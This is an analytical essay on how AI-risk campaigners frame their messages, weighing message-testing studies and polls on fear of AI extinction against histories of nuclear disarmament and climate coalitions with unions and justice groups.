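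The method is best-worst scaling, also called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff. In each of 15 rounds, a respondent saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling. For example, she might see one about chatbots and children, one about layoffs, one about inequality and one about extinction, and pick the one about children as most compelling and the one about extinction as least.

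The arithmetic is simple. With 1,063 people, 15 questions and four messages per question, there were 63,780 showings, or about 3,543 for each message. Suppose people picked a message as best 1,100 times and as worst 700 times. Its score would be

(1,100 − 700) ÷ 3,543 ≈ +0.11.

If people chose at random, each message would be best about 886 times and worst about 886 times, and would score zero.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it ranked fourth of the six themes.

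Coming last here means that people preferred the other messages, not that the message repelled them. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the scores across all 18 messages balance out around zero, and some must be negative even if every message would persuade people to sign a petition. If the extinction messages had been left out, another theme would have come last. If the counts in the example were reversed, the message would score −0.11, even though respondents had picked it as the most compelling of four 700 times.

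An average score can also hide a divided audience. A message that 1,000 people choose as best and 1,000 choose as worst gets the same score as one that nobody chooses as either. This matters to a campaign group, which may need a few thousand committed supporters more than it needs mild approval from everyone.

Each theme was also represented by only three messages. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero. Different wording might have improved the extinction theme's score too, although the team found that a message's theme mattered more than its persuasive tactic.

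Messages about weapons of mass destruction got a modest response, which complicates the usual reading of the results. A weapon built with AI's help could also kill enormous numbers of people, so the scale of the danger may not be what puts people off. An extinction-risk campaigner might do better by explaining how a specific system could help someone make a pathogen than by talking about the end of humanity.

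The team suggests that the extinction message did poorly because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond best to dangers they can relate to their own lives. The team acknowledges that no experiment has shown that these mechanisms operate in the case of AI. The third explanation also fits awkwardly with a survey by Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI*, where 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society. Participants worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control.

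All four authors work for organisations with an interest in campaigns or policy. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns for responsible AI, Jai Bhambra is at the campaign agency Blue State, and Rowan Emslie is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take catastrophic risk seriously, so they had no obvious wish to see the extinction message fail. But they already had a preferred strategy before the test. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reported in July that people saw AI as a threat to their relationships and their children's job prospects, and identified five groups as close to taking civic action.

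A larger problem is that respondents were predicting their own behaviour. In *Tell, don't ask*, Shreedhar (2026) describes a climate campaign she designed and tested with Extinction Rebellion, the British protest movement. People had said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them. According to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, urgent messages and images of flooding close to home worked better when the campaign reached 350,000 people on social media. The same could be true of AI messages, and the flooding result suggests that being concrete helps.

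### The British trial behind the score of 14

Social Change Lab, which researches protest, came closer to measuring action in a preregistered, randomised trial in March 2026. The 3,467 British adults who took part read about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the essay by a technology founder, reports the results as an index of willingness to act, on which environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

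The extinction message scores about a seventh as high as the environment message, but whether the difference in their effects is large depends on what the lab measured before converting the results to a 100-point scale. For example, two hypothetical trials could both measure the share of people who sign a petition, then score the control group as 0 and the best message as 100.

| | Control | Extinction | Jobs | Environment |
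|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A, share who sign | 20.0% | 21.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Trial B, share who sign | 20.0% | 20.3% | 21.2% | 22.0% |
| Index in both trials | 0 | 14 | 58 | 100 |

In Trial A, a campaign that reached 1,000 people would gain 100 extra signatures with the environmental message and 14 with the extinction message. In Trial B, it would gain 20 and 3 respectively. The index is identical for both trials, although a campaigner might reasonably change her leaflets after Trial A and ignore Trial B.

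The index also leaves out uncertainty. The lab's funding proposal on the grants site Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, called for eight conditions. If the British trial used eight, each condition had about 430 people. With roughly a quarter of people signing, a difference between two groups would have to be about six percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The environment message would then clearly beat the control group in Trial A, but the difference between the environment message and the jobs message could be due to chance, as could every difference in Trial B.

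It is also unclear from the index scores what zero represents. If zero is the control group's score, the extinction message slightly increased people's willingness to act. If zero is the bottom of some other scale, the message might have had no effect or even put people off, but only a score below the control group's would suggest the latter.

According to the essay, more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but this figure covers all participants together. Comparing the messages would require separate signing rates for people who read about extinction and people who read about something else.

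The essay also says that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The lab assigned people to read about harms but did not control how angry they became, so the angrier people may already have been more willing to act. Social Change Lab had expected anger to matter, and in an opinion piece for Waging Nonviolence (2025) it described anger as the most obvious ingredient of a successful movement. Preregistration limits how far such expectations can shape an analysis, but an independent replication would still be useful.

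The jobs theme ranked first in the American survey but well behind the environment in the British trial. These results are compatible, because a theme's rank depends on which others are tested, and the American survey did not include an environmental theme. Extinction ranked last in both studies, so it is fairly believable that it is a weak general recruiting message.

The most motivating message may not be the one that holds the broadest coalition together. An Associated Press poll in September 2026 found that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with about 4 in 10 Republicans, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. A campaign that led with the environment might please a green group and make a conservative family organisation uneasy. About 60% of voters supported limits on new data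 centres whatever their party, so the parties differed less over those limits than over environmental concerns about AI.

### Has concern about losing control fallen?

The same essay claims that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more campaigning on existential risk. It attributes the figures to the Seismic Foundation's survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. If concern did fall that far, it would be a bigger problem for extinction-risk campaigners than a low score in a message test.

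The claim is doubtful. Seismic conducted one round of interviews, in June 2025, which cannot show a change over two years. The 67% presumably comes from an earlier poll, which may have asked a different question or covered different countries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which draws on the same Seismic survey, reports that concern about loss of control is steady at around 60% in various polls. It mentions that some polls have found declining concern about AI's harms, but it reports no drop close to half.

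Later polls are also inconsistent with a collapse. An October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News found that 63% thought AI was likely to escape human control and 53% thought it was likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the Politico poll that Common Dreams reported in September 2026, 63% said AI could destroy humanity one day. The ten-point difference from YouGov's 53% is not evidence of a rise, because it is easier to agree that something could happen than that it is likely to.

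High figures like these exaggerate how much people think about the subject, since people may agree with a pollster that AI could kill everyone and then not think about it again for months. Rethink Priorities' *British public perception of existential risks* (2024) asked Britons to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century without giving them a list. Only 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. In the Yahoo survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

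That may have begun to change after all three AI studies ended. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Soon afterwards the polling company Opinium found that almost one in four Britons said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of such warnings, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. People are unreliable judges of why they changed a habit, and most of this group had only cut down. But the result suggests that talk of extinction does affect the public, and a warning from inside an AI company may have an effect that the same warning from a campaigner would not.

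The demand for a pause is also more popular than one might expect from the tests of the extinction message. In the Opinium poll, 37% wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards, and another 18% wanted to stop it altogether. Politico found that 48% of Americans favoured pausing more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing. Many of these people may have been thinking of their jobs, but their reasons need not matter to a coalition built around a demand.

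### Adding a partner's policy to the demand

The tests so far varied the reasons campaigners give, but campaigners can also change what they ask for, which Benford and Snow would call extension. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) tested this for climate policy in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action in the US*. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge policy packages with randomly varied contents, so that researchers can work out how much each element adds to a package's appeal. Climate packages won more support when they included affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee.

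An AI equivalent might combine safety tests for frontier models with limits on automated dismissal. Likely additions include guaranteed retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI and a tax on companies that replace them. In a King's College London survey, more than half of every group questioned, including employers, supported these measures, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*.

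This is encouraging for a broad coalition, but survey respondents can approve a longer package without giving anything up. In a legislature, each new clause may bring a new opponent, and an extinction-focused group may walk away from a heavily revised bill, as in the invented negotiation earlier. An experiment on voters would measure how much they liked the bill, so it would not show whether its sponsors still supported it.

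Bundling also differs from a change of message because it adds a policy that supporters want. People who support a climate package because it raises the minimum wage get that raise if the package passes, but a union gains nothing from hearing an extinction-risk campaigner mention jobs until the bill includes provisions on jobs.

### From public opinion to organisations' decisions

No published experiment appears to have tested extinction and present-harm messages on union members, shop stewards or the staff of rights groups. In the King's College survey, seven in ten workers and 64% of employers were worried about the economic effects of AI job losses. Unions and employers' associations lobby for very different laws, so a worry shared by individuals is a poor guide to which side an organisation will take.

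Union officers have to consider things a general survey leaves out, including what the bill would do for members, who else is in the coalition, how much staff time the work would take and whether a rival union has joined. Members' feelings about the message matter mainly as a drawback, the *f* in the earlier calculation, which depends on whether members are indifferent or hostile. Best-worst scaling cannot distinguish indifferent respondents from hostile ones, because both can pick the message as the least compelling of four.

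Officers may also be more sensitive to a message than their members are. A policy director at a civil-rights group who knows the history of the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety researchers may feel insulted by a phrase that most donors wouldn't notice. Or she may be less sensitive, because she signs joint letters every month and no longer expects to like everything in them. Studies of the public can't show which is more common.

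The London march of February 2026 shows how far the two kinds of evidence can diverge. The technology founder's essay cites the turnout of about 300 as a sign that the extinction message attracts few people. But *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that PauseAI organised the march with others, including the present-harm group Pull the Plug, and that the two groups attended in equal numbers. The turnout is therefore weak evidence of the appeal of the extinction message alone. Pull the Plug, which has other priorities, decided to march beside extinction campaigners only weeks before extinction ranked last in the British trial.

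## Nuclear disarmament campaigns and the groups they tried to include

Decades before anyone campaigned against superintelligence, opponents of nuclear weapons warned that humanity could destroy itself. They also wanted to work with trade unions, churches, feminists and Black civil-rights groups, which had other priorities. Atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities and survivors could describe it, which gave these campaigners an advantage that AI campaigners lack. Their campaigns ran long enough for historians to compare what partners said about the message with what those partners did.

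### What disarmament groups argued about

Robert Benford studied the movement's quarrels over its message in *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* (1993), using fieldwork among groups in Austin, Texas. He distinguished three kinds of dispute:

- A diagnostic dispute is about the cause of the problem. *The Role of Ideas*, a textbook chapter on social movements, gives an example from Austin in the 1980s. Some groups wanted to focus on underlying causes of the arms race, such as the power of the weapons industry, and others on the policies and politicians that fuelled it.
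- A prognostic dispute is about the remedy. A group that wants to abolish nuclear weapons may regard a limit on their number as wasted effort.
- A resonance dispute is about which presentation will win the most support. Two groups could agree entirely about the bomb and still argue over whether to put a photograph of Hiroshima on a poster.

Better wording can settle only a resonance dispute, which is a disagreement about how to present the message. A gentler headline on a leaflet, for example, will not change the mind of a group that blames the weapons industry.

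Benford found that disputes could help a movement as well as harm it. Kretschmer reports in *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* that Benford found the worst factional fights, both internal and with other groups, among the most radical and most moderate groups, which fell apart when they could not settle them. The finding covers one city, and it is uncertain whether being at the extremes caused the fights, since such groups may attract people who would have quarrelled anywhere.

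Kretschmer, a sociologist, calls fights within a movement painful but necessary, and thinks activists fear them too much. In the anti-nuclear movement, for example, feminists joined in large numbers in the early 1980s, and the overwhelmingly white leaders had to answer complaints about racial insensitivity. When a group does split, newcomers have more kinds of organisation to choose from.

She also describes a coalition whose founders lost control of its agenda. Peace groups dominated the Mobilization for Survival when it formed in 1977 to coordinate anti-nuclear work across the United States. They wanted the energy of new local groups, many of which cared more about nuclear power stations than about missiles. The local groups became the majority, attracted more press coverage and pushed the coalition to oppose nuclear power as well as weapons. Leicht predicts something similar for a popular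 AI safety movement, although in this case the founders' issue stayed on the platform alongside the new one.

### The dispute over the 12 June rally

In June 1982, five days after the United Nations opened a special session on disarmament in New York, an estimated 500,000 to 1 million people marched from its headquarters to Central Park (The Michigan Daily, 1982). The marchers included trade unionists, Catholic bishops, Second World War veterans and film stars, according to *Calling to Halt*, a chapter on the Freeze campaign.

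The organisers had been fighting for months. A headline of 20 April reads "War in Peace: The Fight for Position". An archive at the University of California, Los Angeles, lists it under *Clipping regarding the June 12th Rally on Nuclear Disarmament* (1982). The historian Vincent Intondi has written about the dispute in two books and several articles.

According to the HuffPost account *June 12, 1982 and Obama's Trip to Hiroshima*, the planning committee consisted mostly of traditional peace groups and did not want minority organisations to take part. These included the National Black United Front (led by the Reverend Herbert Daughtry), the Asian American Caucus for Disarmament, and Hispanics for Survival and Disarmament. An African American umbrella committee brought in tenants, lawyers, pastors and veterans. Together, these groups formed the Third World and Progressive People's Coalition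 ("Third World" was a name many American activists of colour then used for themselves). It demanded unilateral nuclear disarmament, an end to American military aggression in Central America, and an end to racism in the United States.

The committee's resistance had at least two sources. David McReynolds of the War Resisters League, a pacifist group, said that the march was "not on civil rights or the persistent brutalization of poor Americans". The quoted words are about the march's subject, though Intondi presents them as criticism of letting African American groups march. John Collins, whose group of anti-war clergy helped found the rally committee, gave a less flattering explanation, saying that the peace and environmental movements tended to be white, middle class and "to a certain degree racist", and that many white groups did not know how to work with Third World groups.

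Kretschmer, who relies on Kyle Harvey's history of the period, describes the same committee as divided over how broad its message should be. One side wanted to talk only about freezing the arms race, since a single goal offered the best chance of a tangible win. The other saw a "golden opportunity" to connect nuclear weapons with many other injustices. Her account explains why white radicals and white moderates fought each other, which Intondi's emphasis on race does not, but it cannot explain why Black organisations had to bargain for a place in the leadership.

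#### What the rally committee conceded

Daughtry's group met the committee to look for common ground. In *Saving the World from Nuclear War* (2023), Intondi writes that left-wing and minority-led groups would take part only if they had real representation. Ross (2025), summarising the book in *Book Review*, reports that their position "largely prevailed". The published call for the march supports him on several points. The Daily Tar Heel (1982), a student newspaper, described it nine days before the event.

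| What the excluded groups wanted | What they got |
|---|---|
| Places in the leadership | Half of the leadership was Black, according to HuffPost, or more than half, according to Ross |
| Unilateral nuclear disarmament | A call for a freeze and reductions, and pressure on the United States to "initiate disarmament" |
| An end to military aggression in Central America | Pressure on the United States to stop intervening in the Third World |
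| An end to racism in the United States | Nothing in the call as the newspaper described it |
| Attention to poverty | A call to move military budgets to "human needs" |

These concessions may be smaller than they look. "Leadership" in the first row is undefined and could mean committee seats, speakers on the stage or something else. The committee may also have included the line about "human needs" before the dispute began, in which case it was not a concession.

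The excluded groups objected to what the committee left out and to who was in charge, not to the survival message. They demanded unilateral disarmament, which went further than the freeze that the moderates wanted, and one of them had "Survival" in its name. The rally also shows that a civil-rights leader can put survival first without insulting anyone. Coretta Scott King told the crowd that hopes for equality, justice, economic security and a healthy environment all "depend on nuclear disarmament". Potential partners resent this kind of ranking when wealthy technologists imply it, but King had a record of fighting for those other causes, so her listeners had no reason to suspect her of neglecting them.

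The groups gained representation and the broader message at about the same time, so it is impossible to say which did more to bring them in. A seat without any mention of Central America might have been enough for the Black United Front, or it might have looked like tokenism.

#### After the march

Patrick Lacefield, a leader in several of the member groups, feared that the committee had taken up too many issues and wasted the chance to win something concrete. He noted that the coalition could include groups with differing views on Cuba and abortion, but could not effectively emphasise all these issues. Kretschmer largely agrees, and advises coalitions to concentrate on what unites their members. But she concludes that the infighting did not reduce public support, since the demonstrations were massive. Turnout is weak evidence for this, because most marchers would have known little about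 the committee's quarrels.

Two of the organisers took the opposite view. Cora Weiss, who ran the disarmament programme at New York's Riverside Church, said in October 1982 that nuclear disarmament could not be a single issue and had to be "jobs with peace". Leslie Cagan told Intondi, in an article for the Arms Control Association, that the rally was a "tremendous success", mainly because groups that had never worked on nuclear weapons began to do so beforehand and many carried on for years.

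Cagan was a principal organiser looking back after 35 years, so she may remember the groups that stayed better than those that drifted away. Her claim is about individual groups, so it doesn't establish that the Black United Front and the old peace organisations kept working together. On this evidence, the rally committee succeeded as a coalition for a single event and left behind a larger movement, but it is uncertain whether the alliance at its centre lasted.

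### The Freeze and its single demand

The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign made a narrow demand. It wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to agree to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the bombers and missiles that carry them. Rochon and Meyer's *Coalitions and Political Movements* (1997) analyses the campaign as a coalition and examines its successes and failures.

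In *How to Save the World*, Meyer explains why the campaigners insisted on an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Governments had repeatedly defeated earlier movements by replacing people's fear of nuclear war with fear of nuclear-armed enemies. A freeze would limit American weapons only if the Soviet Union accepted similar limits, so voters who distrusted the Soviets could support it alongside bishops and pacifists.

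Meyer thinks movements grow around demands short enough to fit on a placard. The campaign's demand helped to mobilise huge numbers of people and won some support in Congress. Campaigners held a mass lobby in Washington, demonstrated across the country in 1983 and worked in elections. The new recruits didn't have to share the older groups' opposition to all war, and few of them did.

According to *The Role of Ideas*, California organisers' ballot measure originally called for a nuclear freeze and for spending money from nuclear weapons programmes on "human needs". When polls suggested it would fail, they removed the part about human needs, and voters passed the rest. Opinion may have shifted for other reasons between the polls and the vote, but this is a rare case in which campaigners changed a text because of evidence and then won.

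In New York the phrase "human needs" stayed in the call for the rally, and the crowd was one of the largest in American history. This is compatible with the result of the ballot measure, which left the phrase out, because a ballot measure needs half of the voters, including people who dislike social spending, while a march needs far fewer people who care a great deal. Some potential partners also cared more about the phrase than about the freeze. Black ministers in Harlem compared the military budget with their decaying cities and said that "we are already victims of war". Dropping the budget from the campaign would have removed their main argument for joining.

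#### The cost of a minimal agreement

*Political Mobilization and the Peace Movement in 1980s U.S. Society* describes a mixed movement looking for a minimal consensus, which was "inevitably moderate". Older peace groups had to compromise to reach it, since they thought the arms race was a symptom of a deeper problem and a freeze would leave the other causes of war in place. According to Kretschmer, who draws on Meyer's 1990 history of the campaign, the moderates lobbied politely for small reductions in weapons spending to keep elected officials receptive, while the radicals broke into secure sites, poured their own blood on weapons and hit them with hammers. As the two sides struggled for control, progress stalled and distrust grew.

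The earlier campaign against antiballistic missiles, which shoot down other missiles, had a milder form of the same problem. Some opponents wanted to preserve the deterrent value of offensive weapons, while others saw stopping antiballistic missiles as a step towards ending the arms race. They could work together without settling this disagreement, much as Sunstein's judges do. Then the superpowers signed a treaty that severely limited antiballistic missiles and left both sides able to destroy each other. Supporters of deterrence had achieved their aim, but for peace activists the treaty was, as Meyer remarks, a victory not to brag about.

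Coalition partners who make the same demand for different reasons can disagree about when they have won. This matters less if they get everything they asked for, but protest movements rarely do. A government can offer a concession that satisfies only some partners, even if it doesn't intend to divide them.

### Why the Freeze lost momentum

Meyer attributes the campaign's decline more to government policy than to the narrowness of its demand. He argues that large movements against nuclear weapons form when experts and politicians disagree in public and the losing side turns to ordinary people for help, and that they shrink when institutions again appear able to manage the danger. Officials in Ronald Reagan's administration had talked of being able to "prevail" in a nuclear war. Under pressure from the Freeze, Reagan called such a war unwinnable and returned to arms control. Military spending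 still rose and NATO placed new nuclear weapons in Europe, but protest seemed less urgent.

Something similar had happened twenty years earlier. By 1958 the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) had 130 chapters and 25,000 members. In 1963 the nuclear powers signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, and the movement largely disbanded. Governments then tested more bombs than before, but underground, where the tests alarmed the public less.

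Meyer writes that changes in politics and policy explain more of these movements' rise and fall than changes in their tactics or claims. This is a historian's judgement about a few cases, not a statistical estimate. If he is right, better framing would not have saved the Freeze once arms talks resumed. A wider platform might have kept some partners, since the talks did not address housing in Harlem, but those partners might then have left for a housing campaign.

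Peace groups later broadened their message. *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction* used surveys of American peace organisations in 1988 and 1992, and found that they had moved away from frames like the freeze while the movement was contracting. The end of the Cold War between the two surveys could explain both changes. It made an agreement with the Soviet Union an odd thing to demand, and it allowed people who cared only about the arms race to leave, so that the remaining members were those who had always wanted to talk about more. The surveys therefore don't establish that the broader message drove supporters away.

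Money and staffing are another possible explanation. Disarmament groups competed for members, donations and press coverage, and Kretschmer argues that the factions with the most resources set the terms for everyone else. A shortage of money can therefore look like a disagreement about framing. Kleidman (1994) compared the umbrella organisations of three American peace campaigns: one against war in 1936–37, the test-ban campaign of 1957–63 and the Freeze, which he dates from 1979 to 1986. He argues that paid professionals can discourage volunteers, do the work in their place or help them do more, and that most organisations probably show some mixture of these. A campaign could therefore lose volunteers because of how its staff treated them, regardless of how it framed the issue.

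### The humanitarian campaign for a ban

The campaign that led to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shifted attention from the balance between the superpowers to what a nuclear explosion does to people. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of non-governmental organisations founded in 2007, led the work outside government. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on how a detonation would affect hospitals, food supplies and the climate. The Red Cross warned that no country or relief agency could adequately help the victims. In July 2017, 122 governments voted for the treaty.

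The treaty combined the humanitarian frame with the survival message. In its preamble, governments recognised "grave implications for human survival" alongside harm to the environment, the economy and health. They also acknowledged the suffering of bomb survivors and people harmed by nuclear tests, and the disproportionate effects on Indigenous peoples and on women and girls. This is frame bridging on a large scale, and it resembles what the excluded groups had asked for in 1982. Intondi sees a direct connection between the rally and the treaty. He says the newer campaigners consciously tried to link nuclear weapons with race, gender and economics, and he heard Cagan and Weiss speak at the Women's March to Ban the Bomb in June 2017.

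The Red Cross is the partner that the new emphasis most plausibly helped to bring in. Because it treats the wounded on all sides, it has to be careful about taking positions on military strategy, but it can speak with authority about burns and radiation sickness. However, it had warned about nuclear weapons since 1945, so the campaign gave it a better outlet for an existing concern.

The effect on governments is harder to judge, because any of several other factors could have produced a large vote even if the campaign had used a different message. Many of the governments that voted for the treaty already belonged to regional agreements banning nuclear weapons from their territory. They were also impatient with the slow progress of disarmament under existing treaties. The negotiations took place under United Nations rules that did not give the nuclear powers a veto, and Norway's government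 helped fund ICAN and hosted the first conference.

The coalition's limits are clearer. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations or has joined the treaty. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that attended, voted against it. Campaigners seem to have used the humanitarian message to organise governments that already disliked nuclear weapons, without winning over those that rely on them. A shift in the debate does not reliably help a movement either. When American discussion of nuclear weapons moved from arms control to proliferation, the anti-nuclear movement did not appear to benefit (Heaney 2024).

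The people representing the campaign changed along with its message. Survivors of Hiroshima and people from regions where governments had tested bombs spoke at the conferences. Setsuko Thurlow, who survived the Hiroshima bombing as a schoolgirl, helped accept ICAN's Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. Japanese survivors had also travelled to New York in 1982, but the Freeze demanded nothing for them except the prevention of another war. The ban treaty requires member governments to provide medical care and other help to people in their jurisdiction harmed by nuclear use or testing.

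## Environmental and climate alliances with workers and justice groups

Environmentalists have sought allies among unions and communities of colour for decades. Some of the resulting disputes, like the one over AI, were about a message of future catastrophe. Others were about jobs or who made the decisions, and the message hardly came up. These cases help to separate causes of conflict that are hard to tell apart in the record of AI coalitions.

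### The 1990 letter to the Group of Ten

On 16 March 1990 the SouthWest Organizing Project (1990), a community group in Albuquerque, New Mexico, wrote to the heads of large American environmental organisations that activists called the Group of Ten. They included the Sierra Club, the National Wildlife Federation and the Natural Resources Defense Council. About 100 people signed, among them tribal leaders, clergy and academics. They had four main complaints:

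- The ten had the wrong priorities. The Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society had backed a national monument that took in 13,000 acres of the Pueblo of Acoma's ancestral land. The National Audubon Society and others opposed sheep grazing by a successful Chicano-run project in one of the poorest parts of the country.
- They did not consult. Environmental campaigns closed or restricted industries that employed people of colour, who were "never full participants in the decision-making".
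- Few people of colour held senior posts. The signatories told the ten to stop operating in communities of colour within 60 days, until leaders from those communities made up 35–40% of their staff.
- They took money from polluters. Exxon, Dow Chemical and Waste Management were among their corporate supporters.

The signatories objected to other people deciding what survival required, so softer language would not have addressed any of these complaints. They used alarming language themselves, calling people of colour "clearly endangered species" and describing environmental destruction as a matter of their own survival.

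Their one dispute about framing was over what counts as the environment. Richard Moore, the group's co-director, had asked to take part in Earth Day. High Country News, a magazine about the American West, reports that the organisers told him his issues, such as uranium mining and contaminated groundwater, weren't relevant. Moore defined the environment as "where we work, live and play". An AI safety group that tells a union its concerns are not really "AI safety" excludes those concerns in the same way.

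#### What changed

Michael Fischer, then director of the Sierra Club, told the magazine that he first felt "irritation and resentment", because Moore had never spoken to him. But Fischer was already trying to persuade a reluctant board to fund communities fighting toxic waste, and the letter gave him a new argument. In 1991 he attended a summit of environmentalists of colour, where a panel criticised him and one other director for three hours and then gave them three minutes to reply.

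The Sierra Club began an environmental justice programme in 1992. By 2010 the programme had 12 organisers, most of them people of colour, and a budget of about $1 million a year. That was just over 1% of the club's 2008 revenue, yet the programme's director said no other large environmental group had a substantial staff for this work.

The rest of the Group of Ten changed less evenly. In replies that High Country News collected twenty years after the letter, the Natural Resources Defense Council said it had added environmental justice to its mission statement. The National Parks Conservation Association had started a cultural diversity programme in 1996 and ended it in 2003. The Environmental Defense Fund thought the call to stop operating in communities of colour had ignored its good relationships there. None of the nine organisations that replied reported reaching the 35–40% target. The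 president of Earthjustice warned against crediting the letter alone, because other pressures pushed in the same direction.

The changes met resistance inside the Sierra Club. One board member angrily accused Fischer of turning a conservation group into "a social welfare organization". Kevin DeLuca, a communication scholar, objected on more practical grounds. Money the club spent on cities could not be spent on wild land in Utah, and he thought the wild land was more important. Some extinction-risk campaigners have the same worry about dilution.

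Those campaigners may also misread what a partner is asking for. Leon Guerrero says in *Letter of intent* that the signatories were inviting environmentalists to join a broader struggle for economic and social justice, though many environmentalists assumed they wanted a place in the environmental movement. Hiring organisers of colour for the Sierra Club's own programme would meet only part of the signatories' request. Similarly, a union that complains about an AI safety group may want its support for a campaign on automated dismissal, rather than a better invitation to the group's next protest.

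Consultation also has limits, because members of a community can disagree with each other. In September 2009 the Hopi Tribal Council voted unanimously to ban the Sierra Club and three other groups from Hopi land. The groups' campaigns had helped to close a power station that bought the tribe's coal. Yet the environmentalists had worked with people from the affected communities, and many leaders of the campaign against coal were Hopi or Navajo.

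### Extinction Rebellion and the Wretched of the Earth

The closest climate parallel to the dispute over extinction from AI began in London in April 2019, when Extinction Rebellion (XR) occupied parts of the city for ten days and police made more than 1,000 arrests. On 3 May, according to The Canary, the magazine Red Pepper published a reply to the protests from Wretched of the Earth, a collective of Indigenous, black, brown and diaspora groups. Dozens of other organisations helped write it, including Black Lives Matter UK, Disabled People Against the Cuts and the anti-poverty charity War on Want.

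Extinction Rebellion (XR) launched with a warning that "the future for our species is bleak". *An open letter to Extinction Rebellion*, published in Red Pepper, replied that for many people the bleakness was "not something of 'the future'", because pollution, hunger, floods and displacement had already reached their communities, especially in the global South. It argued that by concentrating on the science, XR was overlooking these people and their history of resistance.

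This is a direct objection to a message of future catastrophe, but the signatories raised several others. XR's main tactic was having supporters get arrested. The signatories called the tactic valid but asked XR to acknowledge that arrest is riskier for people whom the police already target. They also wanted a much broader programme that included reparations, free education, and an end to the arms trade and immigration detention. XR could have mentioned present-day floods in its leaflets without agreeing to any of these other demands.

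The signatories called for zero British carbon emissions by 2030, while XR wanted net zero by 2025. Despite their later deadline, the signatories did not want a weaker climate policy in general. The two sides could have campaigned together for rapid cuts, but the signatories considered justice part of the demand.

In their letter, they praised XR's energy and wrote "from a place of love and solidarity", so it reads as an attempt to change a potential ally. Members of the collective moved from advice towards rejection in a later VICE article, *Extinction Rebellion XR is shaped by middle class white people*, where they wrote that XR "ends up silencing the stories of our communities" and that its core demands were biased.

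#### The response from XR's branches

XR's national organisation does not appear to have replied formally. The signatories acknowledged that it had already held listening exercises and admitted some shortcomings. Its third demand was for a citizens' assembly on "climate and ecological justice", so adding the word "justice" would not have resolved the dispute.

Local branches went further. In November 2019 a working group in Leeds proposed a demand for a just transition that would redress inequalities caused by "colonial, gender and class exploitation", according to the online discussion *Global justice site 4th demand*. After the Black Lives Matter protests of summer 2020, The Nation's *Extinction Rebellion’s Long Overdue Reckoning With Race* reported that several British branches had adopted a fourth demand on justice, although the national body had not. One XR member told the magazine that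 colleagues had spent the year reading about anti-racism because of the criticism. The open letter probably contributed to this, though the 2020 protests clearly gave the question more urgency.

In *Black Lives Matter and the struggle to centre racial justice*, Yassin (2020), a Black former member of Extinction Rebellion (XR), writes that he was "consistently" pushed to the margins of the group. He blames a persistent disregard for people of colour, so his complaint is about how XR treated its members as well as what it told the public.

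A paper co-written by the political sociologist Graeme Hayes argues that stories of coming crisis draw attention away from existing inequalities. It contrasts Extinction Rebellion (XR) with campaigners for a feminist Green New Deal, who avoid such stories. This supports the claim that partners have reason to infer that XR ranks future crisis above present inequality, but a different kind of study would be needed to show that this ranking kept people away.

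The signatories also argued that colonialism and the pursuit of profit had caused both the old injuries and the climate emergency, so a movement that ignored those injuries would misunderstand the emergency. Critics of AI would need to adapt this argument, because the link between biased hiring software and a superintelligence that escapes control is less obvious. The power of a few companies could link them, but a campaigner would have to make that connection explicitly. Saying "AI is already harming people, and it will get worse" puts the two dangers in order without explaining how they are connected.

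### The American split over a fourth demand

XR's American organisation, XR US, tried the wider message soon after it formed in late 2018, when local chapters voted to add a justice demand to the three British ones. Organise!'s *Let’s talk about race and bigotry…* (2019) quotes the new demand, which asked for a just transition that "prioritizes the most vulnerable people and indigenous sovereignty", with reparations for poor communities and people of colour. The demand also mentioned preventing the "extinction of human and all species". The chapters kept the survival message and added a partner's demand to it, which Benford and Snow would call frame extension.

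At least one experienced organiser, Cherri Foytlin, joined the national team because of the demand. "I wouldn't have joined otherwise," Foytlin, a Diné and Latina activist who had fought an oil pipeline in Louisiana, said in VICE's *A Debate Over Racism Has Split One of the World’s Most Famous*.

Several activists tried to have the justice demand removed, and local chapters expelled them for refusing to compromise. In spring 2020 they helped found a rival, XR America, which replaced that demand with the slogan "one people, one planet, one future". Jonathan Logan, one of its founders, thought a movement needed to mobilise 3.5% of the population and could do so only by making no judgements about race, class, politics or religion. "We don't have time to argue about social justice," he said. He wanted room for a Trump-supporting wheat farmer in Nebraska who accepted climate science.

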